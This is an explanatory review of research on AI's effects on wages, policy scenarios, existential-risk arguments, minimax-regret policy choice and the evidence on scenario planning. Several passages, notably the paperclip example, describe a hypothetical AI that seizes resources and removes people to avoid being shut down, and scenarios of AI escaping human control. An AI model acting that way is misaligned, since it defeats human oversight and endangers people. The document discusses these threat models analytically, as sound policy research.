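At first, capital is plentiful but has few uses. Automation lets capital perform more tasks, and the remaining human tasks become more valuable because everything else depends on them. As automation continues, workers crowd into fewer tasks and each worker adds less. Here, the wage peaks when about 55% of tasks are automated. At 80%, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, and further automation changes neither output nor wages unless capital grows.

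More capital can reverse a fall in wages. If the economy in the last row had eight units of capital, the wage would be 2.78. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they spend much of the paper working out which one prevails under different assumptions.

### Four scenarios from one model

The scenarios share most of their parameters. Productivity A is 0.5, capital loses 10% of its value a year, and people discount the future by 4% a year. At the start, machines already do 60.8% of tasks and labour receives 66% of income. The scenarios differ in how machines take over the rest:

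| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The unautomated share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
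| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless remainder stays human, for example for legal or cultural reasons | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The figures of 20 and five years are based on predictions by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the model's two AGI scenarios, wages collapse to about 64% below their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

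The model contains only one representative household, which both works and owns the capital. This household becomes far richer, so nobody in the model suffers from the collapse in wages. In a real economy, the result would depend on who owns the machines, and a ministry would need a different model to study that.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains that the scenarios differ mainly in the distribution of task complexity. The automation limit rises at a rate set outside the model, which is a common criticism of such work. In the business-as-usual scenario, the result depends only on that rate multiplied by the thinness of the distribution's tail. Fast AI progress can therefore produce exactly the same wages as slow progress if the tail of complex tasks is thicker.

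### Changing one number

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and recording how far the result moves. In the model's business-as-usual setting, where some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on how fast the unautomated share shrinks. The paper's formulas and parameters give:

| Yearly fall in the unautomated share | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
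| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | None, after wages collapse |

Faster automation increases wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9% a year. Above that rate, capital accumulation starts to lag behind automation, and above 18% wages fall. A policy that slowed automation would therefore reduce wage growth in the upper half of the table and raise it in the lower half.

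Adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, has an even larger effect. Korinek and Suh give it a 10% share of production and assume that a constant fraction of tasks is automated each period, as in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. If AI also automates research, the outcome reverses again, and output and wages grow without limit within a finite time. Wages in the paper can therefore rise, fall or grow without limit, depending on the assumptions.

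The 18% growth after full automation depends less on AI than it may appear, because it equals (A − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, where A is set to 0.5 and the 2 measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8%. Neither figure depends on how soon AGI arrives.

These tests identify the assumptions that most affect the result, but they provide no evidence that those assumptions are true, however many times the model is run. Whether human work has an upper limit of complexity is an empirical question, and nobody can yet observe how much computing power the hardest tasks would need.

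### What later models add and dispute

Korinek and Suh's paper came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in March 2024. By August 2026 the bureau had recorded no journal version, and the Darden School of Business profile *Anton Korinek* still listed it as a working paper. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a related review that combines several strands of the literature, was published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Trammell and Korinek find it a robust result that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income. They find no robust result for wages, which may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

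In the working paper *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic. They too find that wages rise and then fall as labour's share of income declines, with the peak depending on capital per worker. But they estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, labour's share is still above the level that maximises wages, so further automation should raise pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, with capital held at its starting level, wages would peak when labour received about 71% of income, but labour's share starts at 66%, already past the peak. The equations differ, so the comparison is rough, but the disagreement seems to be mainly about where today's economies are relative to the peak, which data could help to settle.

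Other models have different thresholds. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital is above 1, and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Wages have a separate threshold, so they can rise while labour's share falls.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss interactions between parameters. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) varies the parameters of a simulated economy and uses random forests, a machine-learning technique, to find patterns in the results. Labour's share of income was sensitive to capital per worker, while wages responded mainly to the stock of knowledge. The model leaves out unions and employment protection, so it can't show how much either would affect these results.

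### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a task model to the American economy over the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published it as a working paper in September. The model separates cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, from all others, and displaced workers have to search for new jobs. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

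| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all task instances that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those instances that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

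The top two rows are assumptions and the rest are results. Even in the extreme scenario the average wage rises, which might reassure a finance minister. But that depends on how readily investors supply more capital when its return goes up. The authors assume an elasticity of 3, meaning that capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price. They then rerun the extreme scenario with other values and leave everything about AI unchanged:

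| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, its owners collect more of the gains, and the average wage is lower than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues chose a value of 3 because it is half of a long-run estimate from earlier research. They concede that this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it in a year or two. That is plausible for data centres, but it is a judgment about investors, and whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in the model depends on it.

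The results depend similarly on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust immediately, they end up 42% below their no-AI path, and 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. With very slow adjustment, wages end up 3% above that path, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

The authors also call it surprising that faster research adds so little to labour productivity, well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario. Their model excludes any effect of new ideas on AI itself, so research cannot accelerate automation, and they acknowledge that the figure is therefore probably a lower bound. It is best read as largely a result of that exclusion, not as a finding about how much AI can speed up science.

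The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median GDP outcome was 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. The answers differed from that scenario's inputs, so similar GDP outcomes can result from quite different expectations. Respondents expected more capable AI, but also expected more of it to assist workers than to replace them.

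Korinek and colleagues argue that researchers can potentially measure each of their parameters, so new data will show which scenario is closest to reality. Data on AI use would show whether a scenario's inputs were accurate. To test the equations that turn those inputs into wages and unemployment, economists would have to compare the results with actual wages and job losses.

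## How do policy articles get from a possible future to a recommendation?

A finance minister who accepts one of the economic scenarios for 2030 still has to decide whether to tax computing power, retrain accountants or wait. Journal articles on AI policy try to answer that kind of question, and most rely on argument rather than calculation.

Some of these articles draw a conceptual distinction and work out what a government that accepted it would do differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024), which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, is one example. Legal scholars ask which tools legislators already have and what each one misses. Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI*, published in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2023, distinguishes four models of risk regulation, which Kasirzadeh summarises. In the first, agencies weigh costs against benefits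 in numbers. In the second, the law requires officials to consult the public. In the third, which is the model behind the EU's AI Act, regulators score activities by risk and inspect the riskiest. In the fourth, companies manage their own risks while the regulator observes.

Other researchers analyse or compare policy documents. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) cites as an example Hälterlein's 2025 article in *AI and Society* on Germany's national AI strategy. Such work can show what a government has promised and on what grounds, but not whether the policy works. Researchers also use historical analogy, adapting a remedy for an earlier danger. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), compares slowly growing AI risks to financial crises and suggests developing something like the stress tests that central banks run on commercial banks.

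### Five steps

Suppose an article recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, because AI could help an amateur build a virus. The argument needs five steps:

1. Capability: AI systems will be able to guide an amateur through the work.
2. Mechanism: somebody with that help would order the DNA, assemble the virus and release it.
3. Effect of the policy: checking orders would stop enough of these people. It would not if they could buy from a foreign company that doesn't check.
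4. Value judgement: a lower risk of a pandemic is worth the cost and the delay to honest researchers.
5. Feasibility: the government has the legal power and the staff, and enough other countries will join in.

A scenario mostly helps with two of the argument's five steps, capability and mechanism. A vivid account of the outbreak can make the recommendation feel justified even if nobody has examined the other three steps, but the argument fails if any step fails.

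### Kasirzadeh's two paths to catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. According to Kasirzadeh, most writing on AI assumes that such a catastrophe would be "decisive", meaning a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system. In the usual example, a machine told to make paperclips seizes factories and power supplies and removes the people who might switch it off. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, so it could act this way without malice.

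Kasirzadeh's alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions over the years until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. An illustrative scenario set in 2040 is called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs, and fake recordings have made public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too divided to stop.

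Kasirzadeh recommends different governance for each path to catastrophe. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, states would monitor advanced AI development centrally, much as they do under nuclear non-proliferation agreements. To prevent an accumulative one, a network of bodies would watch individual sectors, share data and look for signs that separate harms were adding up, as financial regulators do for risks to the banking system. Researchers would give equal attention to both paths.

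The AI capabilities assumed in MISTER are modest in one respect, since the scenario includes no superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh also cites real precedents, such as the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and a 2022 experiment in which researchers used drug-discovery software to explore compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. The figures for jobs and wealth are assumptions, but economic models like those of Korinek and colleagues could test whether they are at least compatible with each other.

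MISTER is most useful for showing how one harm can worsen another. A blackout, for example, could do far more damage in a country whose people no longer believe official announcements, and a list of separate risks would miss that connection. The least believable part is that nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and credit. It is therefore poor evidence for a permanent collapse.

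The scenario gives almost no support to the claim that monitoring would help, because it has no version in which the monitors exist. They would have to recognise when accumulated harms were approaching a critical threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves where the thresholds lie to later research. Vredenburgh's comparison with banking shows how hard this could be. Banks ran down their cash reserves for decades, and the system withstood shocks until it reached a tipping point. Stress tests now help central banks look for such weakness, but they use quantities that banks have to report, such as capital and cash, and nobody has an equivalent figure for public trust. Evidence that monitoring would help could come from the record of bank stress tests or from the computer simulations that Kasirzadeh proposes.

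The nuclear analogy has a similar gap. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but trained AI models are difficult to track because anyone who obtains one can copy it. Large data centres are harder to hide.

Forecasts also often leave out the effect of a policy. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different investment policy.

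No scenario could settle the value judgements behind a recommendation. Kasirzadeh argues that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that is right, the two paths may not warrant equal effort, since research may be much more useful on one than on the other. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may weigh security against innovation differently.

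The MISTER scenario is evidence against the feasibility of Kasirzadeh's two-tier system, which Kasirzadeh says could build on existing institutions. In the scenario, hostile blocs have split the world economy, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income. International monitors would need cooperation from these same governments and companies. The system would therefore have to be in place well before 2040. The European Policy Delphi panel wanted global AI governance by 2030 but did not firmly expect it.

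### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A recommendation that rests on one scenario may be a bad one in another. Planners can compare policies across several scenarios without saying how likely each is, and a common way to do so is minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, list flood defences and waste management among its uses. A policy's regret in a scenario is its shortfall from the best available policy in that scenario. If V(p, s) is the payoff of policy p in scenario s, then

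R(p, s) = max_q V(q, s) − V(p, s),

where q runs over all the policies on offer. The planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest. Public bodies like the rule partly because a fixed procedure protects them from suspicions of favouritism.

Suppose a government is considering three policies. Under light rules, companies publish their own safety tests. Under licensing, a public office tests each powerful model before release. A halt forbids training models more powerful than today's. The payoffs below are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

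| Policy | Progress stalls | Steady progress | Rapid progress with accidents | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| Licensing | 70 (10) | 80 (10) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Halt | 40 (40) | 30 (60) | 60 (0) | 60 |

Licensing is not the best policy in any of the three scenarios, but it is never far behind, so the rule selects it.

Adding a scenario in which AI escapes human control changes the choice to a halt. In this scenario, light rules score −1,000, licensing scores −700 because testing catches some of the danger, and a halt scores 0 because it prevents the disaster. The regrets are therefore 1,000, 700 and 0. The largest regret for a halt is still 60, from the scenario of steady progress, but this is now the smallest of the three policies' largest regrets. The choice would still change to a halt even if licensing scored only 61 points below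 it in the new scenario.

A different addition can reverse the choice again:

| Scenarios added to the original three | Light rules | Licensing | Halt | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 60 | Licensing |
| Loss of control that a halt prevents | 1,000 | 700 | 60 | Halt |
| Loss of control that no policy prevents | 40 | 15 | 60 | Licensing |
| Loss of control that a halt prevents, and a separate scenario of vast benefits that a halt forgoes | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | Licensing |

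The figures show each policy's largest regret. If a rival country would build the dangerous system anyway, all three policies score −1,000, so choosing any of them causes no regret. An extreme scenario therefore favours a halt only if a halt would work, which is the step that MISTER leaves open for monitoring. In the last row, under the scenario of vast benefits, light rules score 1,000, licensing 900 and a halt 0. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both kinds of error for a proposed treaty to stop work on superintelligence. A country that wrongly refuses to sign risks extinction, while one that wrongly signs loses economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that do not comply.

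The rule selects the same policy whether loss of control has a 30% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. If the three ordinary scenarios are equally likely, licensing has a higher average payoff than a halt when the chance of loss of control is below about 3%. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, shows how much the result depends on the list of scenarios when the choice lies along a single scale, such as how much electricity capacity Britain should buy. If costs are convex (curve upwards), two extreme scenarios determine the result, and the others make no difference unless they become more extreme. Zachary advises identifying those two and checking that they are reasonable.

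Adding a policy that the rule rejects can also change which policy it selects. For example, a national investment programme could be added that scores −60, 200 and 0 in the original three scenarios. Its largest regret is 140, so the rule rejects it. But its 200 under steady progress raises the largest regrets of light rules, licensing and a halt to 110, 120 and 170, so the rule now selects light rules. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. A lobbyist could do the same by getting a spectacular but unworkable option onto the list.

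Analysts can depend less on a few scenarios by stress-testing strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, as in the robust decision-making that Lempert (2025) describes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Officials also look for "no-regrets" actions, as participants did at a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). People usually use the term for a measure worth its cost in every scenario, such as the regulator's own testing staff. Taken literally, it would mean a policy that is best in every scenario, and the table contains none.

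All these methods need a list of options and a list of futures. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that AI policy often lacks both, because people disagree about what counts as AI and cannot tell which outcomes are possible. Nordström suggests that officials pay attention to how they frame a decision and when they make it. For example, a government could license only hospital systems at first and decide about the rest after two years. A table of regrets still helps show which number or scenario a choice depends on, so that people can debate it.

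### What 81 papers assumed

A scenario of extinction or lost control often changes the result most, so it matters how well the literature supports such scenarios. In *AI going rogue?* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions.

On 27 September 2024, the reviewers searched two large indexes of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science. They combined "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction" with terms for AI, and also searched for "rogue" and "uncontrollable" AI. The search returned 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. The reviewers kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 that did not fit the criteria during the full reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81, using a common coding sheet.

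Their main findings concern four assumptions:

- Many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and infer general ability from success at games or benchmarks.
- A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without showing how a machine would acquire them. One dates the long term from the moment AI becomes conscious of itself.
- Calculated dates and probabilities are very common. One paper concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.
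- Almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, investment, regulation and the companies that own the systems. Progress simply continues.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the literature makes bold claims that often lack support, and that the futures it describes are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. They list questions for readers, such as whether a paper addresses ownership and infrastructure, and whether its authors gain from drawing attention to the danger. As exceptions, they name Thorstad, who disputes that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate, and Leggett, who compares uncontrolled AI to a market economy that already manipulates people for profit.

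The search and selection are clear enough for others to repeat, and the team has published its list of papers. The coding is harder to check because the article seldom gives the number of the 81 papers that make a given assumption, only "many" or "a considerable proportion", and does not report how often the reviewers disagreed. A paper that mentions sentience once could be counted alongside one whose argument depends on it. The usual argument that people could lose control of AI does not depend on sentience, since a system would need only a goal and enough ability to resist interference, as in the paperclip story.

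The search terms may partly explain why social causes are missing. Researchers who study corporate power or weak regulation often don't describe their subject as existential risk, and the team excluded papers that did not focus on it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started from a different term, the EU's "systemic risk", and selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents. Its 13 categories of risk include structural discrimination and governance failures as well as loss of control. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two indexes. *AI going rogue?* (2026), a news item from Bareis's institute, Human-IST, nevertheless reports a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample, which is stronger than the article's wording.

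Some of the criticism is out of date because AI has advanced so much. The review relies on Thorstad for the view that slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity make a rapid rise in capability implausible. Physical limits will matter eventually, but capabilities have grown very quickly since the review's search, and AI now does part of the leading laboratories' research. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 a Google model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Several of the 81 papers cite an old expert survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. The average in the 2023 survey was 2047, so those papers cited a later date than experts soon came to expect.

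Other criticisms apply however capable AI is. An unsupported probability does not become more reliable as AI improves, and a paper that ignores who owns the data centres still leaves out most of what a government could regulate. Sarma and colleagues, who take short timelines seriously, also question what benchmarks measure. Researchers worried about existential risk make a similar complaint about their own field. *Solving the Right Problem*, from Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, describes a project to review models of how AI could cause a catastrophe, because no consolidated overview exists.

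The review by Bareis and colleagues does not fully support the conclusion about plausibility, because it examined what authors wrote, not whether AI could escape control. Weak arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small.

### When is thin evidence enough?

Those who want governments to act on severe risks without agreement on their probability often appeal to ordinary security planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. They select contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with. This is a good argument for preparing, but whether the severe risks from AI are plausible is itself disputed.

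Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, put the burden of proof on people who are confident that humanity will survive. They argue from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects survival has to say how one of these fails. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban it. If neither happens, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably stop dangerous systems. Someone who gives each of these four possibilities a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of destruction at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get below 1%, each would need a chance of more than 68%.

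The exercise makes optimists state their reasons, but its numbers are as hard to justify as the ones Bareis and colleagues object to. Vredenburgh adds that the list assumes a decisive catastrophe. If harms instead accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, a technical limit on AI's power would not make people safe, because systems below that limit could still gradually weaken institutions.

Bareis and colleagues' best counterargument is that officials and the public have limited attention, so time spent on a speculative danger leaves less for present harms and the power of large technology companies. How much this matters depends on what the article recommends. A small office that tests models costs little, can close if the danger fades, and produces some of the missing evidence, so thin evidence can justify it. A worldwide halt would give up large benefits and be hard to reverse if other laws and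 industries adapted to it, so its advocates need a much stronger case, including evidence that it would work.

The precautionary principle, which is meant to settle such cases, roughly forbids policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh shows that whether it forbids a policy depends on how many decisions an official considers together. Suppose each new AI system adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the principle applies at 1%. An official who judges one system at a time would approve all of them, and after 100 approvals the total risk would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An official who considered all 100 together would refuse. Nothing in the principle determines which official is right, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change.

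## Does scenario work improve decisions, and how has it aged?

Advocates of scenario analysis expect officials to make better decisions after working through several possible futures. Researchers have run experiments on scenarios since the 1980s, but they have mostly measured participants' beliefs, which they can record the same day. The results of a long-range decision may take decades to appear.

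### Why a longer story seems more likely

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The second figure should not be higher, because any year with both events also includes the suspension.

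The invasion gives the suspension a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to estimate the probability of a result given its cause than the probability of both happening, and that the first estimate raises the second. In a similar test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this mistake when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and another, unrelated man being over 55.

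Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. They also weren't asked what they would do about the danger. The result still matters for readers of a long causal story such as Kasirzadeh's MISTER, which may seem more likely with each added link.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading for estimating probabilities. Their second reason was that scenarios favor outcomes that require a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. A careful plan can fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to merit its own scenario, even if failure is just as probable overall as success. A set of four AI scenarios will therefore tend to leave out mundane failures, such as an inspector misreading a test result.

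### When every future seems possible

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises, which consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence, on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to a 2006 summary by the economics website Econlib, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. After picturing outcomes such as Quebec leaving and Alberta turning towards the United States, the experts rated them as more likely without lowering the probabilities of the others to match.

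They also gave higher probabilities to events that did not happen. Tetlock had found that open-minded experts generally predicted better than those attached to one big theory, but here the open-minded experts did worst, at least on subjects they specialised in.

Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whether or not Canada breaks up. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios because it depends on how events turned out. Canada held together, and any exercise that makes people take change more seriously will make them less accurate when little changes. The same kind of exercise might have helped people forecasting AI in 2023.

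An organiser can easily correct the adding-up error by dividing every answer by 1.58, which turns a 30% estimate into 19% and brings the total back to 100%. The corrected estimates may still be inaccurate.

### A day with freight scenarios

The experiments closest to a real policy decision concerned American freight transport. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with public agencies choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies invited company heads, logistics managers and government planners to advise them.

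A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. At the workshop, the experts read one scenario each and spent the morning discussing it with others who had the same one. They divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. They then filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch the groups compared their results, and at the end the experts filled in the questionnaire a third time.

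At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Scenarios had made students more confident in one earlier experiment and less confident in another.

When experts changed their advice, the changes tended to match their group's morning scenario. For investments that had done well in the scenario, 63% of changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that had looked wasteful, 69% were towards a less favourable view, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as average to change their answers.

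At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among strategies ranging from specific projects, the least flexible option, to a general allocation of funds. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%.

The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so the workshops had no control group. Nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the experts had spent the day discussing freight without scenarios. Carelessness doesn't easily explain the pattern in the changes, but the groups had just debated and voted on the same investments, so colleagues' arguments may have influenced the answers as much as the scenario did. In the federal study, the questionnaire identified the more flexible strategies, which may have hinted at the desired answer after a day spent on uncertainty. The study's 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27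 people, each judging 13 types of infrastructure, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be.

Phadnis and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the decisions were better. Flexibility has a drawback, since a port that keeps its money uncommitted goes without the crane it needs now. Their results do give people who write AI scenarios a reason for care. After half a day with one scenario, professionals were more in favour of whatever would be useful in that future, so an official who reads only about a secret arms race may well become keener on military spending.

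### Few tests, many reviews

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all with students. In one, decision quality improved, but the students had rated it themselves. A field study had linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but that may only be because successful companies can afford planners.

Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely supports the assertion with robust evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, which covered 52 evaluative studies, similarly noted a shortage of research on whether scenarios influence policy. Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette published a review of reviews in *Futures*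 in 2023 on types of scenario planning and their effectiveness. Combining reviews can organize a scattered literature, but it can't make up for the lack of experiments.

Some researchers doubt that experiments would help, because a laboratory removes most of the office politics, months of argument and changing world that a real exercise involves. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, agree that any effect comes from the whole process and not from one step. But they think researchers can test single steps for effects that contribute to the whole, and repeat a test in a different form and setting to see whether the effect persists.

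Testing whether scenarios improve decisions would not be very hard. A ministry could give half of 200 officials a set of AI scenarios and the other half a plain briefing with the same facts. Both groups would then plan a response to a simulated crisis that neither the scenarios nor the briefing covered, and judges would score the plans without knowing which material each official had read.

### How to judge a set of scenarios

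Waiting to see which scenario comes true is a poor way to judge scenario work, because a scenario's author does not claim that it will. Good decisions also sometimes turn out badly. A city that raises its flood wall and then has twenty dry years may still have been right to raise it. The wait can be long, too. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) analysed expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the last of which could not be scored until 2022.

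Three other things can be checked sooner. One is whether a set of scenarios included what happened. This requires setting thresholds in advance, because a vague enough scenario will fit almost any outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions would work well for this. A single miss proves little, but if 30 of 40 published sets left out what happened, readers would have good reason to distrust how researchers choose scenarios.

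Scenario work can also be judged by whether its warning signs appeared, and in time to be useful. In the RAND report on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some officials could conclude that the trigger is close, while others could object that researchers choose which tasks to hand over and that short tasks are not half of research. The trigger needs an agreed measure before anyone can use it.

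Planners can also check whether anyone acted on the scenarios. Shell's 1972 scenarios included the oil shock, but most of the company's critical decision centres had not acted on them. There is even less evidence about whether AI scenarios lead to action. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and surpassed one benchmark after another without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. The makers of Intelligence Rising survey players before and after the game, but these surveys measure opinions rather than what players later do at work.

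### How old the data are

Reviewers and editors take time, and the studies described earlier had aged before journals published them.

| Study | Data gathered | Journal publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, survey and scenarios | 2022 | 2023 |
| Grace and colleagues, survey of AI researchers | October 2023 | October 2025 |
| Ojanen and colleagues, Policy Delphi | From April 2024 | 2025 |
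| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising | September 2020 to July 2024 | 2025 |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about 11-fold during the two-year delay between Grace and colleagues' survey and its journal publication. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean about 100-fold growth in two years.

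The table overstates the delay for readers who follow preprints. Grace and colleagues posted their results in January 2024, within three months of the survey. Officials who wait for the reviewed version get the results much later, and they can't tell from the journal's publication date how old the answers are.

Dates and lists of what AI cannot do go out of date first. Other findings last longer. The European panel's view that the AI Act depends on well-funded enforcement is mostly unaffected by which models exist. The early role-play games took place before ChatGPT, but the question they raised about who would inspect compliance with a treaty is still open.

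### What people expected in 2022 and 2023

Kilian and colleagues' respondents thought advanced AI would most likely arrive between about 2042 and 2062. A year later, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance that they would by 2047.

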